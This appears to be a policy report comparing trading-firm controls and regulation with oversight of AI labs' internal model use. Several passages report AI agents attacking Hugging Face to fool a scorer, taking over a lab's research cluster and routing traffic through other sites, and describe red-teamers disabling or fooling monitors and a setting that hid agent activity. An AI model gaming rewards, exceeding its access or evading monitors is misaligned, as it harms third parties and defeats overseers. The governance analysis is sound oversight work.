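Paragraph (e) of the US Market Access Rule requires a broker or dealer to review its controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place, and the firm must keep the certificate in its records. Having to sign gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions first, and makes it harder to claim later that the controls were someone else's job.

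Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting mistake he didn't notice, it stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, all believing that Knight complied. The SEC included the defective certificate in its charges. Merrill Lynch also broke the certification requirements, according to *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, a summary of its case.

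The review behind the signature was poor, so better wording wouldn't have stopped Power Peg. Knight's written description of its trading systems at first left out a group that did a large share of its trading. Knight added the desk responsible for the $7.5 million test-data mistake only in July 2012, months after the chief executive had signed. Knight's procedures also required a senior member of the business unit under review to approve the reviewers' work.

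Under Article 9 of RTS 6, the risk management staff must assess the firm's algorithms, approval procedures, emergency arrangements and overall compliance with the law each year. They write a validation report and tell the compliance staff about any deficiencies. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix the deficiencies.

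The FCA found that these self-assessments had improved since 2018, but some firms skipped whole topics, such as outsourced technology. Some firms had external auditors check their work, which often led to a list of improvements that the firm then tracked. The FCA asked only two firms for attestations, formal statements about the progress they would make, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

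### Two Sigma's unapproved changes

Two Sigma, an investment firm, uses computer models to invest its clients' money. In January 2025, the SEC found that its employees had identified weaknesses in the controls on these models by March 2019, but that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Staff who built models didn't need anyone else's approval to change settings that affected live trading.

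The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises its complaint against Jian Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma. Wu had told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts. The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least 14 of them, making them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models, and collected millions of dollars in extra pay as a result.

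A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. When two independent models both favour a share, a firm has some reason to buy more of it, but if the second model copies the first, the firm makes a larger bet with no more evidence. The SEC says the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, and cost some clients at least $165 million.

Two Sigma repaid those clients. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Investment Executive reported. The SEC's acting head of enforcement said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer." Stempel reported for Reuters in September 2025 that prosecutors had also indicted Wu and described him as a fugitive. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

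According to the SEC's dates, Two Sigma had more than two and a half years to close the gap before the alleged changes began. Wu didn't need to break in, so the obvious control was to require a second person to approve each change and to check automatically that the settings in use matched the approved ones. Limits on orders might not have helped, because a model that copies another can produce orders of normal size.

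Like Two Sigma's model developers, an AI agent that edits training code has legitimate access and earns rewards according to a measure it may be able to manipulate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find a way to fool a scorer. Fear of dismissal or prison may restrain an employee, but a lab has no dependable equivalent for an agent.

Labs also need to choose the second reviewer carefully. If two independent reviewers each miss one bad change in ten, both will miss about one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, they may miss the same changes, and the share that both miss could stay close to one in ten. A person, or at least a differently trained model, should therefore approve changes to the controls on agents, such as their permissions and monitors.

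### The labs' safety bodies

Staff on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group review a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still using in May 2026, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

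The Safety Advisory Group can therefore advise against something but can't block it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the labs, urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. It also urged the company to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. RTS 6 is stricter, since it lets a firm send a blocked order only if risk management staff have verified it. A chief executive can still pressure or replace a risk manager, but can't send the order over the manager's objection.

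Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave important safety decisions jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the latter role in October 2024. Kaplan understood the models, but a trading firm that similarly put its head of trading in charge of risk control would break RTS 6. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils reviewed the company's plans for handling dangerous models, and a September revision extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

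These bodies can act only on what they hear about. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 were on call at a weekend, and no committee could have reversed their decision without knowing about it. The bodies also depend on other staff to gather evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders had to argue over whether the team existed, whereas a financial regulator can ask a trading firm for evidence of its risk function, because the law requires the firm to have one.

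Staff must also feel safe enough to object. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that they believed the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work closely with outside researchers. They deny having leaked to the press. This is only one side's account, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI had good reasons. But even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know which rule their colleague broke, so the request in the letter for clear procedures is sensible either way.

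### An internal auditor for a lab

Committees still need someone to tell them whether the controls they approved work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that labs adopt internal auditors, which banks and listed companies already have. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. The paper describes three levels at which they could work in a lab. The last column lists questions that show how each level might have applied at OpenAI in June 2026.

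| Level | What the auditors examine | A question for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the model's own safeguards | Does the research model try to get round barriers during long tasks? |
| System | Access, logging, monitoring and incident response | Why do so many agents share one login to the package store? |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override them and who hears about problems | Who can stop a test on a Saturday, and whom must they tell? |

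Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models, but they can be misleading on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but left open a known security hole that attackers used in 2017. System-level audits look most useful for internal deployment. They need fewer scarce AI specialists than model testing does, and they would have covered the shared login.

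The lab must also decide whether to employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. Its own auditors would know the company and could see secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may not trust the lab to audit itself. Auditors from its safety teams might have to check controls they helped design, so they would need a waiting period first. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab would have to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the lab other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix, with a head of audit inside the lab who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

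OpenAI has started something like the outside half of this arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations as its first assessors, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

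Speed may be the biggest obstacle to relying on auditors. They usually examine high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If one had begun on May 26, around when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet, it would have finished between July 7 and July 21. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. An audit could have found the weak controls before any of this began, but the company would still need someone who can stop a test the same day.

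### When the insider is in charge

A lab risks staff misusing a model as well as the model misusing its access. An internal model may lack some of the safeguards in the customer version, so it could help a researcher break into a competitor's network when the public version would refuse. To prevent this, Stix and colleagues recommend levels of access based on what each person needs, perhaps with security clearances for the highest. They also propose two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise internal use and enforce the rules through monitoring and human review.

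These measures work best against junior staff. But Stix and colleagues also worry that if a lab automates its research out of public view, a few people could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. The people most able to abuse that power would be those who appoint the overseers and decide who gets access.

Until now, a leader who wanted to do something seriously wrong has usually needed many employees' help, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. A leader with enough capable agents would need fewer people. Separation of duties in a trading firm depends on the possibility that the second person might say no. An agent that obeys every instruction from the top removes that protection, even if it never misbehaves in the ways labs usually test for.

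This danger is still speculative, and the evidence on internal models makes it seem somewhat less likely. A lab with an internal lead of a few months at most, like Anthropic's in autumn 2026, has little time to overpower everyone else. The lead would matter more if progress sped up sharply or if labs stopped releasing their best models. A board committee that the chief executive can't override or replace would be a useful precaution, and much easier to set up before anyone needs it.

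### Who pays for a failure

One might expect an own-account trading firm to police itself well because it loses its own money. Suppose a control costs *c* and reduces the chance of a failure by *d*. If the failure would cause harm *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm, the control pays for itself when:

*c* < *d* × *s* × *H*

Society as a whole would want the control whenever *c* is less than *d* × *H*. As with the decision to pause a run, a company that bears a tenth of the harm will reject some controls that are worth up to ten times their cost to society.

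Knight bore nearly all of its $460 million loss. A second technician's check costing $1,000 would have been worthwhile even if it had reduced the chance of the failure by only one in 460,000, but Knight didn't require such a check. A company with a strong reason to be careful can still overlook a danger, particularly one that has never cost it money before. Regulators therefore had good reason to set rules even for firms that trade mainly with their own money.

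At Two Sigma, the clients took the loss first, and the firm left a known weakness unfixed for more than four years. Two cases can't prove that the difference in incentives caused the delay. But when a lab's agents attack another company, the lab is closer to Two Sigma's position than to Knight's, because the other company takes the loss first. Hugging Face wasn't even a client that could take its money elsewhere.

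Labs do bear some of the harm. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused work and added monitoring. The monitoring will increase the computing needed during development by 20 percent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If OpenAI's total computing stayed the same, monitoring would take a sixth of it. That is a substantial sacrifice, because rivals might spend the same computing on better models.

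A lab's own controls deserve more trust against some dangers than others. A lab has strong reasons to prevent the theft of its model weights or the sabotage of its training runs, because it would lose valuable work. It has weaker reasons to prevent break-ins at other organizations, and its leaders might even benefit from a concentration of power. OpenAI has called for "government interventions that shift incentives" as part of slowing frontier development to a safer pace. Publicity can shift incentives too. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an attack that Hugging Face had detected and announced, but a failure that stays inside the lab may never create that pressure.

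## How the law reaches a company with no customers

Lawmakers often regulate a business to protect its customers. A firm that trades only for its own account has none, but the law still has reason to regulate it, because its orders go to the same venues as everyone else's and its mistakes can cost others money. When the SEC (2010) adopted the Market Access Rule, it explained that the risks of market access are present whether a firm trades for itself or for a customer, and that an error in a few securities could spread quickly through the financial markets.

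The SEC described a faulty program that could send $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes. Other traders would suffer the same disruption whether the firm was trading its own money or a pension fund's. Similar reasoning would cover a lab whose agents can reach the internet, because they can harm people who never bought anything from it. Trading law has several ways to reach a company with no customers, but AI law still depends heavily on when a company releases a product.

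### An exemption for floor traders

In the US, a company that makes a regular business of buying and selling securities for itself can count as a dealer, in which case it must register with the SEC. A broker trades for other people, and "broker-dealer" covers both. To trade directly on an exchange, the firm must also become a member, which puts it under the exchange's own rules. Six exchanges fined Merrill Lynch under such rules after the Anadarko order.

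A registered firm that trades outside the exchanges it belongs to must normally join FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. For decades, the SEC exempted exchange members that had no customers and traded their own money through another broker-dealer. This suited traders who worked on the floor of one exchange and occasionally traded elsewhere. But by 2023, the US had 24 stock and options exchanges and many private venues, and some high-speed firms were using the exemption to trade large volumes outside FINRA's direct supervision.

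The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) ended this arrangement and gave firms until September 6, 2024 to comply. It left only two narrow exemptions, one for certain orders that an exchange forwards elsewhere and one for the stock portion of combined stock-and-option orders. About 64 firms had used the old exemption, according to the law firm Katten's *FINRA Gains Greater Jurisdiction and Members*.

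One of the biggest gaps was in US government bonds, which trade entirely outside the exchanges. Firms that hadn't joined FINRA didn't have to report their trades in these bonds, so FINRA received a report only if the other side of the trade was a member.

Some firms objected that FINRA membership would cost too much and that regulators already had enough oversight, since exchanges could contract with FINRA to supervise their members and regulators had a database of orders. The SEC replied that these contracts can end, and that under them FINRA has to apply each exchange's rules as that exchange interprets them. With its own members, FINRA can decide what to investigate.

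The SEC first proposed the change in 2015, so closing a known gap took eight years. The exemption was reasonable when the SEC wrote it, but the firms it covered later changed. AI laws that assume a lab's most important models are the ones it sells could become outdated in the same way, and probably faster.

### The European licence

The EU exempts companies that trade only for themselves from licensing, except those most likely to affect the market. Its main law on investment firms, MiFID II, originally required a licence for own-account traders that were members of a trading venue or had direct electronic access, which means sending orders through a member's connection. A 2024 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out that earlier rule.

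High-frequency firms can't use the own-account exemption either. They must also keep records of their trading in time order, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series* explains. A firm has to check at least once a month whether its trading counts as high-frequency. The test takes account of how many messages the firm sends, and ESMA (2017) advises that a venue must, on request, give the firm an estimate of its average number of messages per second. This estimate makes the firm's own assessment harder to get wrong.

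The EU has since loosened one part of these rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, ESMA found that national systems treated direct electronic access differently and recommended dropping the licence requirement for firms that use such access only for their own trading. The 2024 amendment removed that requirement within certain limits, PwC Legal reports. Member states had until September 29, 2025 to put the change into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/790* (2024).

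A firm that trades its own money through a bank's connection may therefore no longer need a licence, although a high-frequency firm still does. This probably loosens the controls less than it seems, because the bank must still check the orders sent through its connection.

National regulators enforce these rules, and their approaches have differed. ESMA (2026) issued its February briefing partly to reduce differences in how regulators supervise pre-trade checks, testing and outsourced trading systems.

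### The broker in between

The Market Access Rule doesn't directly bind a hedge fund that is neither a broker-dealer nor a member of an exchange. The fund has to trade through a broker, and each order reaches the venue under the broker's identifier. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier, even trades it had no part in choosing.

Some brokers once let customers use the broker's identifier to send orders straight to a venue with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC found that these brokers might not know what their customers were doing, and that some relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The rule ended naked access by requiring the broker to apply pre-trade checks to every order.

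The fund now has to pass the checks whichever broker it chooses. The SEC can concentrate on a limited number of brokers instead of inspecting the software of every fund that trades. This works because orders can reach the venue only through a broker.

### The order database

American regulators can also look up orders without first asking the firm that sent them. Exchanges and broker-dealers report orders in shares and options to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators use to follow trading across markets.

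The SEC has been cutting the database's costs. It approved savings in September 2025, and in March 2026 it reduced how long the database must keep data and how much processing it must do, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In April, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on broader changes, citing privacy and cybersecurity as well as cost.

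On November 20, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail database from the exchanges and associations that run it. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the plan would save more than $100 million a year and replace industry fees with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same information. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

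The proposal would also require firms to keep most of the clocks they use to record trading within 50 milliseconds of official time. A faulty router sending 1,000 orders a second would send 50 in that time. Two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds if one were fast and the other slow. Investigators could still reconstruct a failure like Knight's, which lasted 45 minutes, but they couldn't always tell from the timestamps which of two fast firms had acted first.

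Privacy has been as contentious as cost. An industry group called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and earlier in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped requiring firms to report data that identified individuals. A similar database of AI agents' actions would be even more sensitive, because it could contain a lab's code, its research plans and its staff's conversations with the models.

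### What California and New York require

Two US states have passed laws that explicitly cover a lab's internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with European and proposed federal rules, as they stood in January 2026. The two state laws are nearly identical in what they require for internal use, but they differ in how they find out about labs and incidents:

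| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter, confidential | Every quarter, confidential |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury may be imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
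| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents | No |

Both laws define "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model, so a lab doesn't have to publish the usual transparency report for an internal-only model. But a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

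The quarterly summaries could show a regulator that a lab has begun to use a more dangerous model. However, the lab writes the summaries itself and doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to check them independently. Charnock and colleagues add that SB 53 doesn't specify what a lab should disclose about internal deployments. A quarter is also long enough for a whole incident to happen between summaries. OpenAI's agents went from their first file in the package store to the end of the attack on Hugging Face in 66 days.

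The deadlines for incident reports are shorter, but they depend on someone recognising an incident. If the attack on Hugging Face had counted as a critical safety incident, and the deadlines had run from July 20, when OpenAI learned of its role, New York's would have been July 23 and California's August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so neither law would have made it act sooner.

If the reporting period had started with the security alert of June 27, New York's deadline would have been June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. California's would have been July 12, one day after the break-in. But the staff on call that weekend thought the run could continue, so they probably would not have reported the alert as a critical incident.

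Whistleblowers could give regulators an earlier warning. California requires large labs to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised them. The state's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who looks after a package store and notices something odd. Monthly updates are also slow. Someone who raised a concern on May 26, when agents were already reaching the internet, might have received only one update before the break-in.

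### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unclear on whether it covers models that a lab uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act could cover most such use.

The case is strongest for AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools they need to do a job. The Act applies to a company that puts a system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying the system for the company's "own use". An American lab that gives its Paris office an internal coding agent is arguably doing that. The Act also covers users based in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses there. A research agent that runs only in California might therefore fall under the Act if the lab's European staff use its results.

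The case is weaker for the models themselves. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, which apply once a company has placed the model "on the market". A lab that keeps a model to itself hasn't done this in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

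Pistillo responds with Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent needs tools and access to other computers to do useful work, so a model that a lab uses as an agent would nearly always meet this test. The European Commission's guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of one placed on the market.

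But the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the training code for a lab's next public model is arguably essential to providing a product, while one that the lab uses only to prove theorems might not be.

The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for cases such as models built for safety experiments, and shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. They rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement with it isn't independent support.

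Pistillo's argument about systems is persuasive because it's hard to see what "own use" means if it excludes a company using its own system. The argument about models depends more on a recital, which can help courts interpret the Act but can't create an obligation by itself. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a lab can choose the interpretation that suits it.

Even Pistillo's reading of the Act excludes research and testing done before a system goes into service. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model that only a few staff used. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was testing, so the Act might not have applied even if it generally covers internal deployment.

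### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, details how a company can meet its obligations for models the Act covers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

For a model on the market, the company must also give regulators a detailed report that describes how it has used the model, including to develop or test other models, and outlines how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. For an internal-only model, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which the code calls a "high-level description" of its processes. Regulators could therefore learn much less about how a lab uses a stronger internal model than about how it uses the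 one it sells.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps shared by these laws, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a lab can't tell whether it means the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the lab relies on the results. The EU's test for high-frequency trading is easier to apply because it counts messages, and the trading venue has its own record of them.

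Another gap arises because a lab can keep changing an internal model, while most of the laws require assessments at fixed times or after changes that the company considers important. Suppose a lab decides to report any change that raises a model's score on a coding test by at least five percent. If it makes 20 changes that each raise the score by two percent, the total effect is:

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

The score has risen by 49 percent, but no single change was large enough to report. A rule that compared the model with the last version the lab reported would require a report after the third change.

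The third gap is that a regulator with the power to demand documents about an internal-only model may not know the model exists, because such a model has no outside users to report on it. New York's register reduces the problem by identifying the developers, but it doesn't list their internal models.

This last gap seems the most serious, because a regulator with good information could clarify a vague definition or ask for an extra assessment. The gap probably makes it harder to find models than companies, since only a few companies can train frontier models and regulators already know their names.

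### A federal bill with no penalty for internal use

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how a broad duty can have little effect when a model stays inside a lab. The bill, which went to the Senate commerce committee, would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

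This duty would arguably apply to an internal-only model too. But as Kwon and Casper point out, the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A lab could refuse to take part, keep using the model internally and never trigger the ban. Congress could fix this by penalizing the refusal, although the department would still have to know which models to ask for.

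### Looking for a gateway

The law can reach a hedge fund through its broker because the fund's orders have no other way into the market. AI would be easier to regulate if agents also had to act through a company that the lab didn't control.

Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, are one possibility. They know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can switch them off. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the size in one of Kwon and Casper's examples. If it uses 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes:

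10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The provider could see from its billing records that a lab had used 100,000 chips for a month. It could then tell a regulator that a large new model probably existed, without reading any of the lab's code. If the lab split the work between two providers, each would see only part of it, so the regulator would have to combine their reports, much as the order database combines reports from many firms.

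However, a cloud provider couldn't check what agents do as easily as a broker can compare an order for 300 shares with a limit. The provider sees only that the chips are busy, and it would have to read an agent's session to find out whether the agent is repairing a program or stealing a password. Labs would have good reason to object to that, especially when the provider also develops AI.

A cloud provider could more easily enforce a limit on computing. Kwon and Casper suggest that the rules could apply to a lab once it has used a set total amount of computing to run a model. This would be harder to evade than a vague test of "extensive" use, but they acknowledge that the amount of computing may not reflect the risk. The provider would also need a strong reason to cut off one of its largest customers. Brokers have one because they are responsible for their customers' trades, and cloud providers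 would probably need a similar legal duty.

Network operators, which carry a lab's internet traffic, can usually tell where data is going and how much there is, but encryption hides most of the content. That information might have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents were attacking it. But the agents sent some of their traffic through other websites, including one that took screenshots, so an operator might have seen only a connection to an ordinary service. An operator would also have missed the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, because that happened inside the company's own network.

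### When the lab owns the data centre

Both ideas are weaker when a lab owns its computers. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so a duty on cloud providers would require one part of Google to check another. SEC staff don't let a broker's sister company adjust the broker's checks during trading, and a regulator would have similar reasons to distrust Google's checks on itself.

A rule that covered only rented computers would also give other labs a reason to build their own. The SEC applied the Market Access Rule to all exchanges and similar venues partly to stop firms from avoiding it by moving their trading to wherever the rules were weakest.

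A broker-dealer that trades its own money as a member of an exchange has no outside broker to check its orders, so the Market Access Rule requires the firm to run the checks itself. Lawmakers could put the same kind of duty on an AI lab, whether it rents its computers or owns them.

Proving that the lab had complied would be harder, because a lab that owns its data centre may hold the only full record of what its agents did there. A legal duty to check agents' actions would therefore need to come with either a record that the lab can't alter or inspectors who can examine its systems without being invited.

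## Proposals to let outsiders see internal use

The least demanding proposal is for labs to describe how they use their own models. California and New York already require quarterly summaries, but labs have much freedom over what to include. Charnock and colleagues listed questions that such a report should answer.

### What a lab could report

The questions fall into four categories. A lab could have a legitimate objection to answering in each, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a way round it:

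| Category | Example question | What the lab might fear | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far ahead of the public models is the internal one, for example at hacking? | Rivals learn of a new model long before its release | Tell regulators and auditors first, and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | How long do agents work without direction, and what share of changes to the training code does a human expert review? | Rivals learn how the lab works | Publish a general summary and share the details in confidence |
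| Safety measures | Has the lab tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Attackers learn where the monitors are weak | Publish the type of safeguard but not how it works |
| Governance | Which uses does the lab forbid, and who has access? | Weak procedures embarrass the lab | Let outsiders review them confidentially |

The lab would publish a general report and give regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller one. It would do this every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the lab must list its internal models. Such a list could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the company took ten days to find and shut down the copies of its research model.

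A lab's own AI agents, like outside attackers, might learn from a public report. A trading firm can publish its capital limit without this risk because its order-routing software won't read the report, but a lab's agents may read anything on the internet, including a description of the monitors that watch them. This is a good reason to keep the details of monitoring confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide how many training-code changes a person reviews.

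Reports are also hard to check. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a regulator could later hold a false statement against them. But a lab can leave out a lot without making a false statement. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

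The public statement was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

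Reports on internal deployment might also have missed the ExploitGym tests. Charnock and colleagues ask only about models that do privileged tasks, and being tested isn't one of those tasks. OpenAI could therefore have answered all their questions truthfully without mentioning the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### METR's examination of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report went further because outsiders examined the models themselves. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' unedited chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

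According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR added its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. A METR researcher had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. An AI agent's notes are usually in its chain of thought, which monitors can read.

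METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

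METR could also cover models that had no release date by examining companies at intervals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do this kind of work itself, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

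To get the companies' cooperation, METR let them leave silently, avoided inviting comparisons between them, and dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore can't tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring. This is a serious loss, because a company that looked worse than its rivals would have had a strong reason to improve. Financial regulators sometimes keep firms anonymous in their reviews too, but a trading firm can't withdraw from a review partway through.

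METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one later exercise, whose August to October dates match METR's work at Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up research. That work went deeper but covered only one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the public can't tell whether the answer would have embarrassed Anthropic.

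### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who works inside a lab all year would be less likely to be surprised than one who visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous assessments by outsiders who can see the same information as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would examine how the lab monitors its agents, what it lets them do and whether its models are aligned. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be responsible for the lab's response, and evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to the government.

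This proposal explicitly covers internal testing, so it would have applied to ExploitGym. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might also have connected the message board that one team saw in May with the alert that another team investigated in June.

The METR researcher at Anthropic found a flaw that testers who could only send questions to the model from outside would almost certainly have missed. Changing a single setting on a computer caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

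Labs worry that evaluators will overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, separate rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. An evaluator under such restrictions might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than the lab's own engineers, who may be free to join one.

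The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a US bank, a federal court made the bank hand over a report that its security consultant had written. A lab that invites evaluators in may likewise be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, which it could avoid by refusing them. This is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory, so that the more open labs aren't at a disadvantage. Illinois's SB 315 moves in that direction by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

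There may also be too few qualified people to do the work. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. A company that has been attacked by AI agents would know what to look for, but it would also have to examine a supplier of models to its own industry.

### Source code and model weights

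Trading firms defeated a proposal that would have given regulators much deeper access. In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading. It would have required covered firms to archive their source code and let CFTC and Justice Department staff inspect it without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and that the CFTC could already subpoena it when it had a reason to. They also doubted that the government could keep copies safe. Earlier that year, the government had disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of millions of federal employees.

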